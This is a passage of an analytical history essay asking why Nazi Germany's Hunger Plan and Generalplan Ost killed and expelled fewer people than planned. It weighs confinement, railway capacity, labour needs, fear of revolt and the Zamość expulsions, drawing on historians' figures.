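Walls and armed guards did not keep food out of the ghettos of occupied Poland. Feferman describes how children small enough to fit through gaps in the walls smuggled in food for their families. A Jew with a job officially received 1,220 calories a day, and a refugee from another town 807, so many more would have died quickly without this smuggling. In the Warsaw ghetto, which held more than 400,000 people, over 80,000 died of hunger and disease before the mass deportations began in July 1942. That is about a fifth, over a much longer period than the prisoners' first winter.

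These cases suggest that confinement accounts for much of the difference between the camps and the cities. Confinement let the Germans starve people with few guards, while exposure, exhaustion and disease made the prisoners die faster. The capacity explanation is therefore convincing for cities like Kiev, where the Germans wanted to withhold food but could not keep people away from it.

### The railways

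The Germans also lacked railways. In the interview, Tooze said there were too few high-volume lines running from west to east to supply the three main columns of the invasion. Soviet track was also wider than German track, so engineers had to convert it before German trains could use it. The planners found it convenient to assume that much of the army would live off the land. The shortage of railways was therefore one reason for the Hunger Plan, as well as an obstacle to shipping the grain to Germany.

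It also ruled out mass emigration to Siberia. Germany had already had trouble moving far fewer people over much shorter distances. In October 1939 Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, began to send Jews from Vienna, Ostrava and Katowice to Nisko, a town in the south-east of occupied Poland. His superiors ordered a halt within days, citing technical difficulties, after he had sent about 5,000 people. They also wanted trains and housing for ethnic Germans arriving from the Baltic states. The SS closed the Nisko camp in April 1940.

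In the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed, the SS worked much faster at first. Between 1 and 17 December 1939, it sent almost 88,000 Poles and Jews to central Poland on 80 trains, or about 5,200 people a day. At that rate, it would have deported all 4.4 million people on its list in about two years and four months.

Germany could not keep up the deportations to central Poland. Hans Frank, who governed the region, complained that the trains were delivering destitute people whom his officials could not house or feed. In March 1940 Göring banned further deportations without Frank's consent. Heydrich's staff tried again in January 1941 with a plan to deport more than 800,000 people that year. They had moved about 25,000 when the army claimed the railways in March.

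The deportations of December 1939 count against the view that a lack of trains alone would have stopped Generalplan Ost. Over a full year, that rate comes to 1.9 million people, more than the 1 to 1.5 million a year that the plan required. But the trains travelled only a few hundred kilometres, and western Siberia was thousands of kilometres away. If each round trip had taken five times as long, the same trains would have carried about 380,000 people a year, or roughly 11 million in 30 years, which is about a third of the lowest total in the drafts.

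Germany could have built more track and rolling stock over those decades, but it would also have needed somewhere to put the deportees, or a decision to let them die on arrival. Frank's complaints show that trains were only part of the problem even in Poland, where one German official could delay another's deportations by refusing to accept the deportees.

### Food as a motive and as a limit

Food shortages gave the Germans a reason to kill, but they also made it harder to maintain the soldiers, police and farm workers on whom the occupation depended. The shortages can therefore be counted among the limits on a starvation plan, even though withholding food requires none.

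The motive went back to the First World War. As Tooze told Rees, Germans of every political persuasion in the 1920s believed that the British blockade had killed between 600,000 and 750,000 people, mostly women and children. Nazi planners concluded that people would starve in the next war, but that they would not be Germans. Feferman writes that some Nazis also blamed Jews for the hunger of the First World War and regarded starving them as punishment. A German army memorandum read at Nuremberg gave combat troops first priority for food, followed by other soldiers, German civilians and, last, the people of the occupied territories.

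Local shortages could then lead directly to murder. Feferman explains that when food ran low in an occupied area, German officials feared serious unrest but did not want to feed everyone. One response was to kill those they considered "surplus mouths", starting with the Jews. In Crimea in late 1941, General Erich von Manstein, the senior army commander there, told his troops that a considerable part of the population of enemy towns would have to starve. *Food and Genocide* (Gerhard 2009) examines the same link between food policy and genocide through Backe's career, and cites earlier work by Götz Aly and Susanne Heim and by Gerlach.

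Yet the occupiers also needed food and people to produce it. In August 1941, during the battle of Smolensk, the army diverted large numbers of soldiers to bring in the harvest. It also began to release certain groups of prisoners, mostly Ukrainians, largely to help with the harvest, and had freed about 280,000 by January 1942. The army still depended on supplies from Germany. Collecting the food took men it could have used elsewhere, although the planners had expected the conquered land to feed the army with little effort.

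By November 1941 the Germans had also introduced the rationing that the planners had rejected in May. Feferman gives the maximum daily rations in the towns as about 1,200 calories for people doing useful work, 850 for others, and 420 for Jews and for children under 14. The Germans issued even these amounts only when they decided that a town had used up its own stocks, and only if deliveries to Germany would not suffer. Later, when the war was going worse, they sent some townspeople to live in the countryside, although the original idea was to seal cities to keep their people away from the farms.

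Germany's food gains were modest. Gerhard cites estimates that foreign food rose from 9.8 per cent of Germany's supplies in 1938/39 to 14.8 per cent in 1942/43. The later figure covers food from all the occupied and allied countries, so Soviet land contributed only part of the increase.

Food therefore does not belong on the same list as guards and trains. With more guards, the Germans could have kept more people from finding food. In the case of the Hunger Plan, more food would probably have saved lives, because the Germans would have had less reason to starve the cities, although they could also have freed some of the soldiers who were bringing in the harvest.

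The murder of the Jews did not depend on a food shortage. Feferman notes that there is no record of starvation among Jews in Germany itself, where food was more plentiful and the government was wary of alienating the Jews' neighbours. The regime still deported and murdered Germany's Jews.

### The millions who did starve

One objection to the capacity explanation is that the Germans starved millions of Soviet people, so they must have been able to carry out at least part of the plan. Snyder's total of 4.2 million deaths is between 14 and 21 per cent of the number Backe expected. The plan may also have contributed to deaths on the Soviet side of the front, which this total leaves out. By occupying Ukraine, Germany deprived the rest of the Soviet Union of much of its grain without having to police any cities there.

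But most of the 4.2 million were prisoners or died in Leningrad. Without these two groups, roughly 600,000 to 900,000 people died of hunger out of about 60 million under occupation, or 1 to 1.5 per cent. Many of them were Jews in ghettos, whom the Germans had also confined. Among people who could still move around, the policy caused great suffering but killed far fewer than Backe had intended.

It is also doubtful whether the dead prisoners should count as a partial success of the original plan, which targeted the industrial cities of the north. Gerlach's account suggests that the army starved so many prisoners partly because it could not starve those cities. The objection does refute the stronger claim that the Germans could not starve people in large numbers, since they could do so wherever they could keep their victims away from food.

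Defenders of the defeat explanation can still say that the plan never had a proper test, because Germany did not capture Moscow or Leningrad. Both cities were far from the black-soil farms and relied on grain that came by rail, so an occupier might have starved many of their inhabitants just by stopping the trains. The mass starvation in Leningrad during the siege makes this plausible. Minsk fits the argument less well, since it also lies in the forest zone and people there found food in the surrounding countryside. However, it was a much smaller city.

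Even so, Moscow and Leningrad together had only about 7.5 million inhabitants before the war. If all of them had died, the toll would have been between a quarter and three-eighths of the number Backe expected to starve. Most of the others lived in smaller towns and in the countryside, where it was easier to grow food or buy it from a neighbour and where the Germans had even fewer men to stop them.

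## The view that the need for labour and fear of revolt changed the plans

The German army already held Soviet prisoners of war behind barbed wire, and most of those it captured in 1941 were dead by February 1942. A shortage of guards therefore cannot explain why any survived. In the autumn of 1941, Hitler decided that he needed the prisoners as workers. Supporters of the labour explanation argue that the regime then began to limit killing that it had the means to continue.

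### The turn to prisoner labour

German planners expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months and then send soldiers home to the factories. By late October 1941 mud had slowed the advance on Moscow, and the army faced another year of war in the east. Germany was short of workers because so many men were in uniform.

On 31 October Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces' high command, announced Hitler's decision in the *Directive of Field Marshal Keitel to Various Military and Government Agencies* (1941). In the English text, Mazal Library's *Use of Prisoners of War in the War Industry*, Keitel called the lack of workers an "increasingly dangerous hindrance" to the arms industry and said nobody could be sure how many soldiers the armed forces would discharge, or when. Hitler had therefore ordered the large-scale use of Russian prisoners in the war economy. Keitel suggested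 putting them to work for very low wages in mines, arms factories and farms, and on railways and coastal defences. He also wrote that the prisoners would produce nothing without "adequate nourishment".

Only ten days before Hitler's order, Wagner, the army's quartermaster-general, had cut the rations of prisoners who were not working. The two orders were compatible, since the army meant to feed the workers and let the others die. But it often failed to feed the workers too. The death rate peaked after Hitler's order, and the number of prisoners at work fell because so many were ill or in quarantine. Conditions did not improve much until June 1942, when supplies were moving more reliably and the camps held far fewer people.

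In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had once been available and only 1.1 million were left. He thought Germany could have avoided its current difficulties by putting them to work in time.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the number of prisoners the decision saved. About a million were still in the camps in February 1942, and Germany captured about 2.4 million more before the end of the war. If they had died at the rate of the first winter, about 2 million of them would have been dead by 1945, but between 1.1 and 1.3 million actually died. The difference is less than a million, and better supplies account for part of it. The turn to prisoner labour therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the number of people Backe expected to starve and the number who did.

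Some historians doubt that the order was a reversal. They argue that the army had always regarded the prisoners as a reserve of labour and that the collapse of its supply system ruined this plan. But Hitler had at first resisted bringing large numbers of Soviet prisoners to Germany to work, so his order did change policy there.

The demand for civilian workers grew later. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, a regional Nazi party leader, in charge of finding labour, and Sauckel's officials seized people across occupied Europe. By August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, 2.8 million of them Soviet citizens. This demand came too late to explain why, by the end of 1941, the Germans had given up starving whole cities. Local commanders already needed workers in the autumn of 1941, but the drive to bring Soviet civilians to Germany had barely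 begun.

In *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, Himmler (1943) told his generals that in 1941 the Germans had not yet valued masses of people as "raw material, as labor". He did not regret the deaths of prisoners for their own sake, but called them "deplorable now for the reason of lost labor". He put the dead at tens and hundreds of thousands, although about two million had died in the first winter alone.

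In the same speech, Himmler told his officers to be ready to colonise the East with Backe as soon as the war ended. Eight months after Stalingrad, he still spoke of settlement as the SS's great task for the next 20 years. This supports the view that the regime had postponed Generalplan Ost. It also suggests that the prisoners' value as workers would not have protected other Slavs for long once Himmler no longer needed their labour.

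### Fear of revolt

Gerlach argues that the Germans could not cut off the food supply of whole cities without provoking major uprisings. Nazi leaders had reason to fear this because, as Gerlach (2016) explains in *Hunger policies and mass murder*, they blamed Germany's defeat in 1918 on a collapse of morale and believed that hunger had helped cause both the collapse and the revolution that followed.

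Yet before the invasion, some officials thought that starving Soviet cities would weaken the people most likely to revolt. According to an essay on the blog pvewood (2023), the idea appealed to Nazis and army officers partly because they expected communists and Jews, who were concentrated in the cities, to lead any resistance. No large uprising broke out in Kharkov or Kiev during the hungry winter of 1941, so the officials who feared one may have overestimated the danger. But the labour explanation depends less on whether their fear was justified than on whether it changed what they did.

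The best evidence that resistance changed policy comes from the Zamość region. Tooze describes how the SS divided the Polish inhabitants into four groups by age, sex and supposed political danger. It separated men and women who could work and sent children with unrelated old people to villages whose Jewish inhabitants the SS had already murdered. It sent those it considered most dangerous to Auschwitz and Majdanek. Many Poles fought back, and tens of thousands fled to the forests. The SS needed thousands of German police, soldiers and auxiliaries for the round-ups, and its local commander, Odilo Globocnik, had given up by the summer of 1943.

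Officials also worried about how people outside the areas they were clearing would react. In April 1942 Erhard Wetzel, a racial expert in the ministry for the occupied eastern territories, criticised an SS draft of Generalplan Ost. He wrote that Germany could not kill the Poles as it was killing the Jews, because neighbouring peoples would expect the same treatment later. Wetzel did not object to killing Jews, and in October 1941 he had drafted a letter proposing to gas those who could not work.

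In May 1942 Hitler suspended the order to shoot captured Soviet political officers because German commanders believed the order made Soviet troops fight harder. This shows that the regime could drop a killing policy for practical reasons, at least when it did not regard the killing as an end in itself.

But fear of revolt could also lead to more killing, as in Feferman's account of Crimea. After recent revolts by Jewish prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibór, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in camps in the Lublin district on 3 and 4 November 1943. Most were forced labourers, some in workshops that supplied the army. Himmler was willing to lose these workers, although he had regretted the loss of Soviet workers in his speech at Posen a month earlier.

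### The killing of Jewish workers

The Lublin shootings are part of the most serious evidence against the labour explanation. The regime killed Jewish workers throughout the years when it was desperate for labour, often over the objections of its own officials.

In 1941 Keitel treated Jewish workers and Soviet prisoners differently. In an order of 12 September, published by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Keitel Bans Wehrmacht Contacts with Jews in the East* (1941), he forbade the armed forces to use individual Jews as preferred helpers or to give them papers certifying that they worked for the army. He made an exception only for Jewish labour columns under German supervision. Seven weeks later he announced the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners for labour.

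That autumn Friedrich Übelhör, the German governor of the district around Łódź, objected to the arrival of more Jews in the city's crowded ghetto, which produced goods for the war. *The Destruction of the European Jews* (Hilberg, 2023) reports Himmler's reply that war production had become "the favorite reason for opposing anything at all". Heydrich told Übelhör that the trains would come on schedule. Himmler already treated the economic argument as an excuse, although the dispute was about overcrowding and not yet about killing.

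In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked whether he was to kill all the Jews in his territory, regardless of the economy and the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry for the occupied eastern territories replied in December that economic considerations should play no part.

Seraphim, the logistics expert in Ukraine, proposed starving the large cities, but in the same report he asked who would produce anything there if the Germans shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved much of the urban population. He saw that the policies undermined the economy they were supposed to serve, though he didn't object on moral grounds.

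In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army commander in central Poland, asked the high command to delay the removal of Jewish workers until the army had trained replacements. He estimated that 300,000 of the region's roughly one million industrial workers were Jewish, and that about 100,000 of those were skilled. The army removed him from his post within weeks. Himmler agreed to keep some Jewish workers in camps under SS control, but said that one day they too would disappear, as Hitler wished.

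The need for labour delayed some deaths. At Wannsee, an official from Göring's economic planning office asked Heydrich not to deport Jews working in essential war industries until replacements were available, and Heydrich agreed. The SS kept the Łódź ghetto until August 1944, largely because of its workshops. When it deported the Jews of Hungary to Auschwitz that year, it selected perhaps a quarter of them for work and killed most of the others on arrival.

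The Nazi regime also used work to kill many Jews. In *The Systematic Character of the National Socialist Policy*, Longerich counts deaths from the conditions in ghettos and work camps as part of the extermination programme that the regime began to carry out in the spring of 1942. Feferman writes that some German officials in occupied Poland wanted to profit from Jewish labour, while others wanted to starve the ghettos to extract the wealth they thought Jews were hiding. Those who favoured labour won some of these arguments for a time, but even employed Jews received too little food to live on.

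### Who counted as a worker worth keeping

The regime decided who would live according to a racial order in which Jews were at the bottom, and it applied this order to other groups as well. If it had decided by economic need, skilled Jewish workers would have been among the last people it killed.

When the army released prisoners to bring in the harvest in August 1941, it considered ethnic Germans, Balts, Ukrainians and men from the Caucasus, but excluded Russians, who made up the great majority of the prisoners and could have harvested grain just as well. German units also shot many prisoners because they looked Asian, and killed about 50,000 Jewish soldiers of the Red Army. The Germans executed fewer prisoners as labour grew scarcer. Jews gained little from similar changes outside the camps. Feferman notes that the Germans eased their food policy in the occupied Soviet towns when the war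 turned against them, but by then they had murdered most of the Jews there.

Political calculation also affected how the Germans treated different groups. Feferman writes that the Baltic states and the northern Caucasus were exceptions to the harshest food policy for political, strategic or ideological reasons. The Germans hoped to win allies there, so they valued the inhabitants for more than their labour.

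Even Slavs whose labour was useful were not safe. Himmler told his generals at Posen that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch was finished. Slave labour had been part of the settlement plans from the start. According to Tooze, in the autumn of 1941 the SS ordered camps to be set up in Poland, from which columns of slave workers were to begin construction for Generalplan Ost.

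The planners intended to depend on Slav workers only temporarily. Tooze writes that they set aside land for German farm labourers because they could not fully Germanise the region while German farmers relied on Slavs to work their fields. SS veterans were still to run some large estates with Slav labourers. The regime generally kept Slavs alive while it lacked Germans to replace them, but it was willing to kill Jews before it had replacements.

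### Was there a plan to change?

This view is correct only if the regime had adopted the plans it is said to have changed. There is little doubt that it had adopted the plan to murder the Jews, and Himmler approved Generalplan Ost, but historians still disagree about whether the regime adopted the Hunger Plan. Kay (2006), in *Germany's Staatssekretäre, mass starvation and the meeting of 2 May 1941*, argued that senior officials at the meeting had accepted mass starvation and even welcomed it enthusiastically.

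Arnold and Lübbers reply that Kay misread the evidence. One of the two documents he took for minutes was an agenda prepared beforehand. Kay also thought that Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east, and General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, had probably attended the meeting. Arnold and Lübbers show that Rosenberg and Jodl met each other that morning in Rosenberg's office. Rosenberg then went to see Hitler and did not meet Thomas until the next day.

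They also contrast Backe's aims with those of Thomas, who in March had already asked whether Germany should exploit the Soviet economy or dismantle it. Three days after the meeting, Thomas wrote another memorandum calling for more farm and industrial production in the conquered land. There had been a similar conflict over Poland, which Hitler at first wanted to impoverish while the armed forces pressed to restart its factories. The argument for using people as workers instead of starving them therefore predated the labour crisis of late 1941, although most of its advocates were concerned with output rather than the people's welfare.

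Kay responded to these criticisms in *Revisiting the Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941* (2008). In 2010 he published a revised German version of his first article. Its title calls letting people starve a strategy of mass murder, so he evidently kept his main claim.

Arnold and Lübbers are convincing about who attended the meeting and what the documents are. Their argument that the meeting reached no agreement damages Kay's case less than it seems to. They themselves write that Backe could have made his demand only on Hitler's instructions, that Hitler had accepted millions of deaths, and that Hitler did not need his subordinates' consent. In a dictatorship, an aim that Hitler had approved and officials had worked out in written guidelines can reasonably count as a plan, even without a vote or a signed order.

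Arnold and Lübbers think Hitler and Göring issued no order for the Hunger Plan partly because they feared leaks and opposition within the armed forces. Without an order, nobody had to revoke the plan to abandon it, and local officials could allow food into a town without disobeying Hitler. Even if the plan was only Backe's demand, historians still have to explain why the occupiers starved far fewer people than he expected.

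### A decision made in an unfinished war

The labour shortage can reasonably be counted as evidence for the defeat explanation too. Keitel's directive connects the shortage to the continuing war, because the factories were waiting for soldiers whom the army could not release while the Soviet Union fought on. If Germany had won in 1941, many of those men would have gone home and Hitler would have had less need of the prisoners.

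But the failure to win did not by itself force the regime to feed anyone. It could have kept starving the prisoners, and it largely did for several months after Hitler's order. It later kept more of them alive because its leaders had changed their minds about what the prisoners were worth. Those leaders faced the same labour shortage when they decided to kill Jewish workers.

Fear of revolt is harder to separate from a lack of men than the need for labour is. An occupier with twice as many police has less reason to fear hungry townspeople or angry peasants, so part of the apparent restraint in Zamość was due to a shortage of force. Extra police would not have eased the shortage of labour in the mines and factories, and might have made it worse, since the factories could have used those men.

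## Whether victory would have freed the missing capacity

If Germany had beaten the Soviet Union, the army could have sent many soldiers home, and the railways would no longer have had to supply a distant front. According to the defeat explanation, the regime could then have used those men and trains to carry out its plans, so the shortages of 1941 and 1942 resulted from Germany's failure to win. Supporters of the capacity explanation have to show that Germany would have lacked something essential even in peacetime.

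Generalplan Ost is the best test of whether victory would have freed the missing capacity, because the SS meant to carry out most of it after the war. SS officials divided it into a small plan, for measures they could take during the fighting, and a large plan that would take 25 to 30 years after a German victory.

### What the drafts required

Himmler commissioned five versions of Generalplan Ost between 1940 and 1943, as Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues explain in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*. Konrad Meyer's planning department wrote four of them, and Heydrich's staff wrote the other.

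| Version | Written by | Area | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1940 | Meyer's department | The parts of Poland that Germany had annexed | 3.4 million Poles to remove |
| July 1941 | Meyer's department | Central Poland and land to the east as well | First sketch |
| November 1941 | Heydrich's staff | Poland, the Baltic states, Belarus, parts of Ukraine, the Leningrad region and Crimea | 31 million to remove, up to 10 million settlers, 30 years |
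| June 1942 | Meyer's department | Poland and parts of the Baltic states, Ukraine and the Leningrad region | 4.8 million settlers, 25 years |
| 1942 to 1943 | Meyer's department | All of central Poland, Estonia and Latvia, with Bohemia, Moravia and Alsace-Lorraine | 20 years, never finished |

The figure of 31 million comes from the version by Heydrich's staff, which historians know mainly from Erhard Wetzel's comments of April 1942. Wetzel thought the SS had miscalculated. An abridged essay in the Serbian weekly Vreme, apparently Michael Burleigh's chapter from *Virtual History*, summarises his corrections. The SS had started from 45 million inhabitants, including five to six million Jews whom Wetzel expected Germany to have killed before the removals began. But it had also overlooked births, among other things. Wetzel expected 60 to 65 million people in the area, of whom Germany would have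 to remove 46 to 51 million.

In June 1942 Meyer dropped his proposal to deport the inhabitants of the eastern territories, because he thought Germany needed their labour. He wanted to move them onto the land of collective and state farms and give them property rights there. Heinemann explains in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Umvolkung* (2003) that this plan would still have killed people on a huge scale, through forced labour and the emptying of the cities. Meyer wanted three million fewer people in the Leningrad region alone, and he did not explain what would happen to those people.

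Defeat cannot explain this change, because Meyer made it just before the German summer offensive of 1942. He seems to have adapted his plan to what Germany could manage. But Himmler told his staff that they had misunderstood him, and that he wanted all of central Poland to be German within 20 years, not just a network of strongpoints.

A German victory would probably have encouraged him further. The plans had already grown in 1941, when Germany expected to win quickly. The German educational website Lernen aus der Geschichte describes how planners that year proposed moving the ethnic German frontier 1,000 kilometres east. Victory would therefore have expanded the plans as well as the means of carrying them out, and the regime might have fallen further behind its plans even if it could expel more people.

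Money would not have been a serious obstacle. The planners' estimates ranged from 40 to 67 billion Reichsmarks. The 1942 estimate was 45.7 billion, or about 1.8 billion a year over 25 years. Germany spent more than 45.7 billion on its armed forces in 1941 alone, so it could have paid for the programme in peacetime even if the real cost had been several times higher.

### The shortage of settlers

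Meyer needed 4.8 million settlers and thought he could find 5.6 million, a margin of 800,000 that he reached by counting people who were not German. According to Heinemann, the 5.6 million included Germans from Germany, ethnic Germans from other countries, "Germanic" settlers, the Baltic peoples and the Gorals, highlanders from southern Poland. Nazi officials also hoped to send three million Dutch people east and set up a company for the purpose in 1942, but few Dutch farmers went.

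At first sight, the settlement of annexed Poland suggests that Meyer could have found enough settlers. By January 1944, 353,000 ethnic Germans and 370,000 Germans from Germany were living there, most of whom had arrived since 1940. That is about 180,000 a year, compared with the 192,000 a year Meyer needed.

Germany could not have kept bringing in ethnic Germans. Most of them came from areas that had fallen under Soviet control, and once they had left, there were few others to bring. The SS was soon moving the same people twice. Heinemann and colleagues report that it took Lithuania's 45,000 Germans to western Poland in March 1941 and sent 22,000 of them back from July 1942. About 22,000 people in Lithuania lost their farms to make room for the returning Germans.

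Most of the remaining settlers would have had to come from Germany itself, where people were leaving the land for the cities. Meyer complained about this in a lecture in January 1942 and called for Germans who would accept hardship and put the renewal of their race above their private wishes. He and his colleagues planned to merge the small farms of south-western Germany and resettle the displaced families in the east.

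Germany had tried to settle Polish land in peacetime before. Between 1886 and 1918, the Prussian Settlement Commission bought estates in Posen and West Prussia and divided them among German farmers. It settled about 22,000 families, an average of perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 people a year. The commission had to pay for its land. The SS could seize farms and give them away, so it would surely have attracted more people, but it would have had to settle about 40 times as many each year as the commission did.

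Demobilised soldiers were the obvious source of men to fill the shortage, and Hitler imagined veterans farming the east with weapons at hand, but only after 12 years of service. German factories also needed the returning soldiers, as Keitel's directive on prisoner labour shows. Each man released from the army could have become a factory worker, a policeman or a settler, but the defeat explanation is convincing only if Germany had enough men for all of these jobs.

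### The trial at Zamość

The SS made its one large attempt to carry out the plan in the Zamość region of south-eastern Poland. In November 1941, it had expelled 2,089 people from seven villages there as a test. A year later, Himmler declared the region the first German settlement area in central Poland (Pulvermacher, 2023, *‘Aktion Zamosc’ and its Entanglements with the Holocaust*). The SS had just murdered most of the region's Jews. It began to expel the Poles on 24 November 1942, the day after the Red Army finished encircling the German forces at Stalingrad.

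Men from the SS, the Gestapo, the army and two branches of the uniformed police surrounded each village early in the morning. They gave the inhabitants 15 to 30 minutes to pack and took most of them to a former prisoner-of-war camp in Zamość, where SS examiners sorted them by supposed racial value and ability to work.

By August 1943 the Germans had deported about 50,000 people. Polish accounts often give a figure of about 110,000, perhaps because they include those who fled. Pulvermacher uses German records to show what happened to the deportees:

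| Destination or outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Forced labour in Germany | Almost 39,000 |
| Villages whose Jews the Germans had deported to their deaths | Almost 7,000 |
| Auschwitz | More than 1,400 |
| Died in the camps where the SS held them, or escaped | About 814 |
| Judged suitable to become German | About 600 |

Almost four in five of them went west to Germany, although the SS had planned to clear Eastern Europe by sending people to Siberia. The racial examinations yielded almost no additional settlers. Heinemann (2021) estimates in *Raumordnung im Nationalsozialismus* that about 8,000 people died as a result of the operation.

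The SS brought in about 13,000 German settlers, but many of them did not stay. Thousands of Poles had escaped to the forests and joined the underground, which attacked police stations and the new farms. In the village of Cieszyn, former inhabitants burned down 90 farms and killed 160 people. Some settlers fled, and others sold their animals. The region had produced a surplus of food before the expulsions, but afterwards it needed supplies from elsewhere.

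The Germans responded with massacres. In December 1942 a reserve police battalion shot 165 villagers in Kitów, mostly women and children. But the massacres did not restore control. In March 1943 Major Schwieger, who commanded a motorised police battalion, reported an uprising by about 800 fighters. He wrote that the German police were too weak to defeat them, that the Polish police were unreliable, and that he needed the army and the air force.

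Senior Nazis, among them Frank, Göring and the district governor, Ernst Zörner, also objected because they feared unrest behind the front and heavy economic losses. According to Pulvermacher, they agreed that central Poland should become German in the long term. On 20 February 1943 Himmler tried to calm his critics by stopping all planning not needed to settle ethnic Germans in the district. The deportations continued as operations against partisans until August, but by then the settlement scheme had failed.

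Defenders of the defeat explanation can reasonably argue that Zamość was a poor test. The SS was short of police because of the war, and Frank and Göring would have had less reason to object without a front to protect. News of Stalingrad may also have encouraged the underground. Between late 1939 and early 1941, when Germany was winning, the SS deported several hundred thousand people from western Poland without facing an uprising.

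But the Poles of Zamość also fought because they had seen the Germans murder their Jewish neighbours, and underground newspapers warned them that they might be next. Poles would have had the same reason to resist after a German victory, especially if Germany had extended the expulsions to the rest of Poland. With more troops available, Germany might have defeated the resistance, but resisters could still have driven settlers from their isolated farms.

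### How the planning lapsed

Yad Vashem's view that the Nazis lost interest after Stalingrad is broadly right about the practical work, but the planning went on longer. Rudawski (2017) dates work on the plan from June 1941 to the spring of 1943. Heinemann places the official halt in the second half of 1943 and says some parts of the project continued until the end of the war.

The planners themselves had plenty of resources. Himmler had allowed Meyer to choose his staff without regard to military service, and the German research foundation gave 510,000 Reichsmarks for the work between 1941 and 1945. So the regime was still paying planners to design settlements on land that the Red Army was retaking.

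Heinemann gives three reasons for the halt: the course of the war, a growing shortage of willing settlers, and the flight of ethnic Germans from the Red Army. The first and third were matters of the war itself. By the end of 1944 the SS had moved about 250,000 Germans from the Soviet Union to western Poland, reversing the movement its planners had intended.

The lack of willing settlers is harder to attribute to defeat, because Germany had too few farmers for the plan even in June 1942, when Meyer counted Latvians and Polish highlanders among his settlers. The war must still have made recruitment more difficult, since few families would choose to farm near a retreating army.

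### What the rates imply

The relation between killing rates and years of control also applies to removals. Suppose that the SS had to remove 31 million people in 30 years and could sustain each of its wartime rates throughout, that nobody returned, and that the population did not grow.

| Basis for the rate | People removed per year | Total after 30 years | Share of 31 million |
|---|---|---|---|
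| The plan itself | 1.03 million | 31 million | 100% |
| 410,000 deported from annexed Poland in about 15 months, to March 1941 | 320,000 | 9.5 million | 31% |
| 800,000 Poles driven from their homes in five years, 1940 to 1944 | 160,000 | 4.8 million | 15% |
| 50,000 deported from the Zamość region in nine months | 67,000 | 2 million | 6% |

Pulvermacher's figure of 410,000 includes Jews and is higher than Tooze's 305,000, which covers the period to the end of 1940. The figure of 800,000 from Heinemann and colleagues covers only non-Jewish Poles. The last row is the least useful guide to the whole plan, because Zamość was a single region and the SS could have cleared several at once with enough police.

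Germany held Kiev for about two years, Minsk for three and Lublin for almost five. If three years is a reasonable average, the SS would have removed only about 3.1 million people in that time even at the rate the plan required, and just under a million at its best sustained wartime rate.

On these figures, the lack of time limited the plan more than the slow rate did. The SS had about a tenth of the years it needed, but its best rate was almost a third of the one it needed. Tripling the rate would have raised the total to about 3 million, whereas 30 years of control would have raised it to 9.5 million. Both time and capacity were therefore binding limits, and neither change alone would have completed the plan.

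But Wetzel, correcting for births, expected the non-Jewish population to reach 60 to 65 million, compared with about 40 million in the original calculation. If births accounted for most of the difference, the population would have grown by roughly 700,000 to 800,000 people a year. Even at its best wartime rate, the SS would have removed people more slowly than births replaced them, so it could not have finished however long Germany stayed in control.

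This is the strongest numerical argument for the capacity explanation, but it assumes that birth rates would have stayed normal under German rule. Hunger, forced labour and the separation of families would have reduced births. Wetzel also proposed limiting the number of Russians by promoting contraception and abortion and by withholding medical care from infants. The regime might therefore have reduced the population without deporting many more people.

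The wartime rates also overstate progress, because the SS would have had to move most of the people expelled from western Poland again. They had gone to central Poland, which Hitler decided in March 1941 to make German within 15 to 20 years. A doctor near Zamość wrote in his diary about a woman whom the Germans had expelled from the Poznań area with her parents. Three years later, the Germans deported her husband to Auschwitz, sent her five children to another district and put her on a train to Germany, from which she escaped.

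### Could victory have tripled the rate?

To meet the plan's timetable, the SS would have had to expel people at more than three times its best sustained wartime rate. It could certainly have found more guards after a victory. If one in ten of the three million soldiers who invaded the Soviet Union had stayed to help with the expulsions, the security force of about 105,000 men would have almost quadrupled. If expulsions had increased in proportion, they would have reached about 1.2 million people a year, more than the plan required.

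Frank's objections, and then the army's need for trains, limited the deportations of 1940 more than the number of guards did. Germany came closest to peacetime conditions that summer, after it had defeated France and before it invaded the Soviet Union, yet the SS removed people at less than a third of the rate that Generalplan Ost would require. Peace would have returned the trains, but the SS would still have needed somewhere to send the deportees.

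The destination would have been an even greater problem for the larger plan. In his order for the invasion, Hitler set a final line from the Volga to Archangel, far west of Siberia. Even if the army had reached that line, Germany would not have controlled Siberia, where Heydrich's staff wanted to send 31 million people. It would have had to conquer Siberia too, force what remained of the Soviet state to accept the deportees, or drive them across the line and leave them there.

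The regime could also have solved the problem by killing people closer to home instead of expelling them to a place that could not feed them. It had already let about two million prisoners of war die, and it could have held the intended deportees in camps and let them die in the same way. This would have required fewer trains and no agreement from anyone in Siberia, but the regime would have lost workers it wanted for its building projects.

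### How historians imagine a German victory

The essay in Vreme describes a scenario in which Germany takes Moscow in 1941, Stalin dies and the Red Army collapses. Fighting would probably have continued, because the Soviet Union had arms factories beyond the Urals. But Germany would also have found more collaborators once people believed the communists were finished. About a million Russians helped the German forces even though Germany did not win, and more than a quarter of a million people fought on its side.

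Germany's policy after a victory would have depended on which officials prevailed. Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, wanted to rule through dependent states and turn other nationalities against the Russians. In the northern Caucasus, the army allowed people to leave collective farms and reopen places of worship, and it won considerable support. But Rosenberg had little influence on most of these questions. Hitler despised the Slavs and wanted to exploit them as a colonial population, while Himmler wanted to remove them. The essay concludes that Rosenberg's policy was the least likely result of a German victory.

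Rivalry between agencies had slowed deportations to central Poland, and peace would not have ended it. Officials responsible for food wanted to keep the collective farms because they could easily take grain from them, so they would have clashed with anyone who wanted to divide the land among settlers. But the most powerful men in the regime agreed on the general aim. Disputes between agencies might have delayed expulsions in some regions without protecting the population for 30 years.

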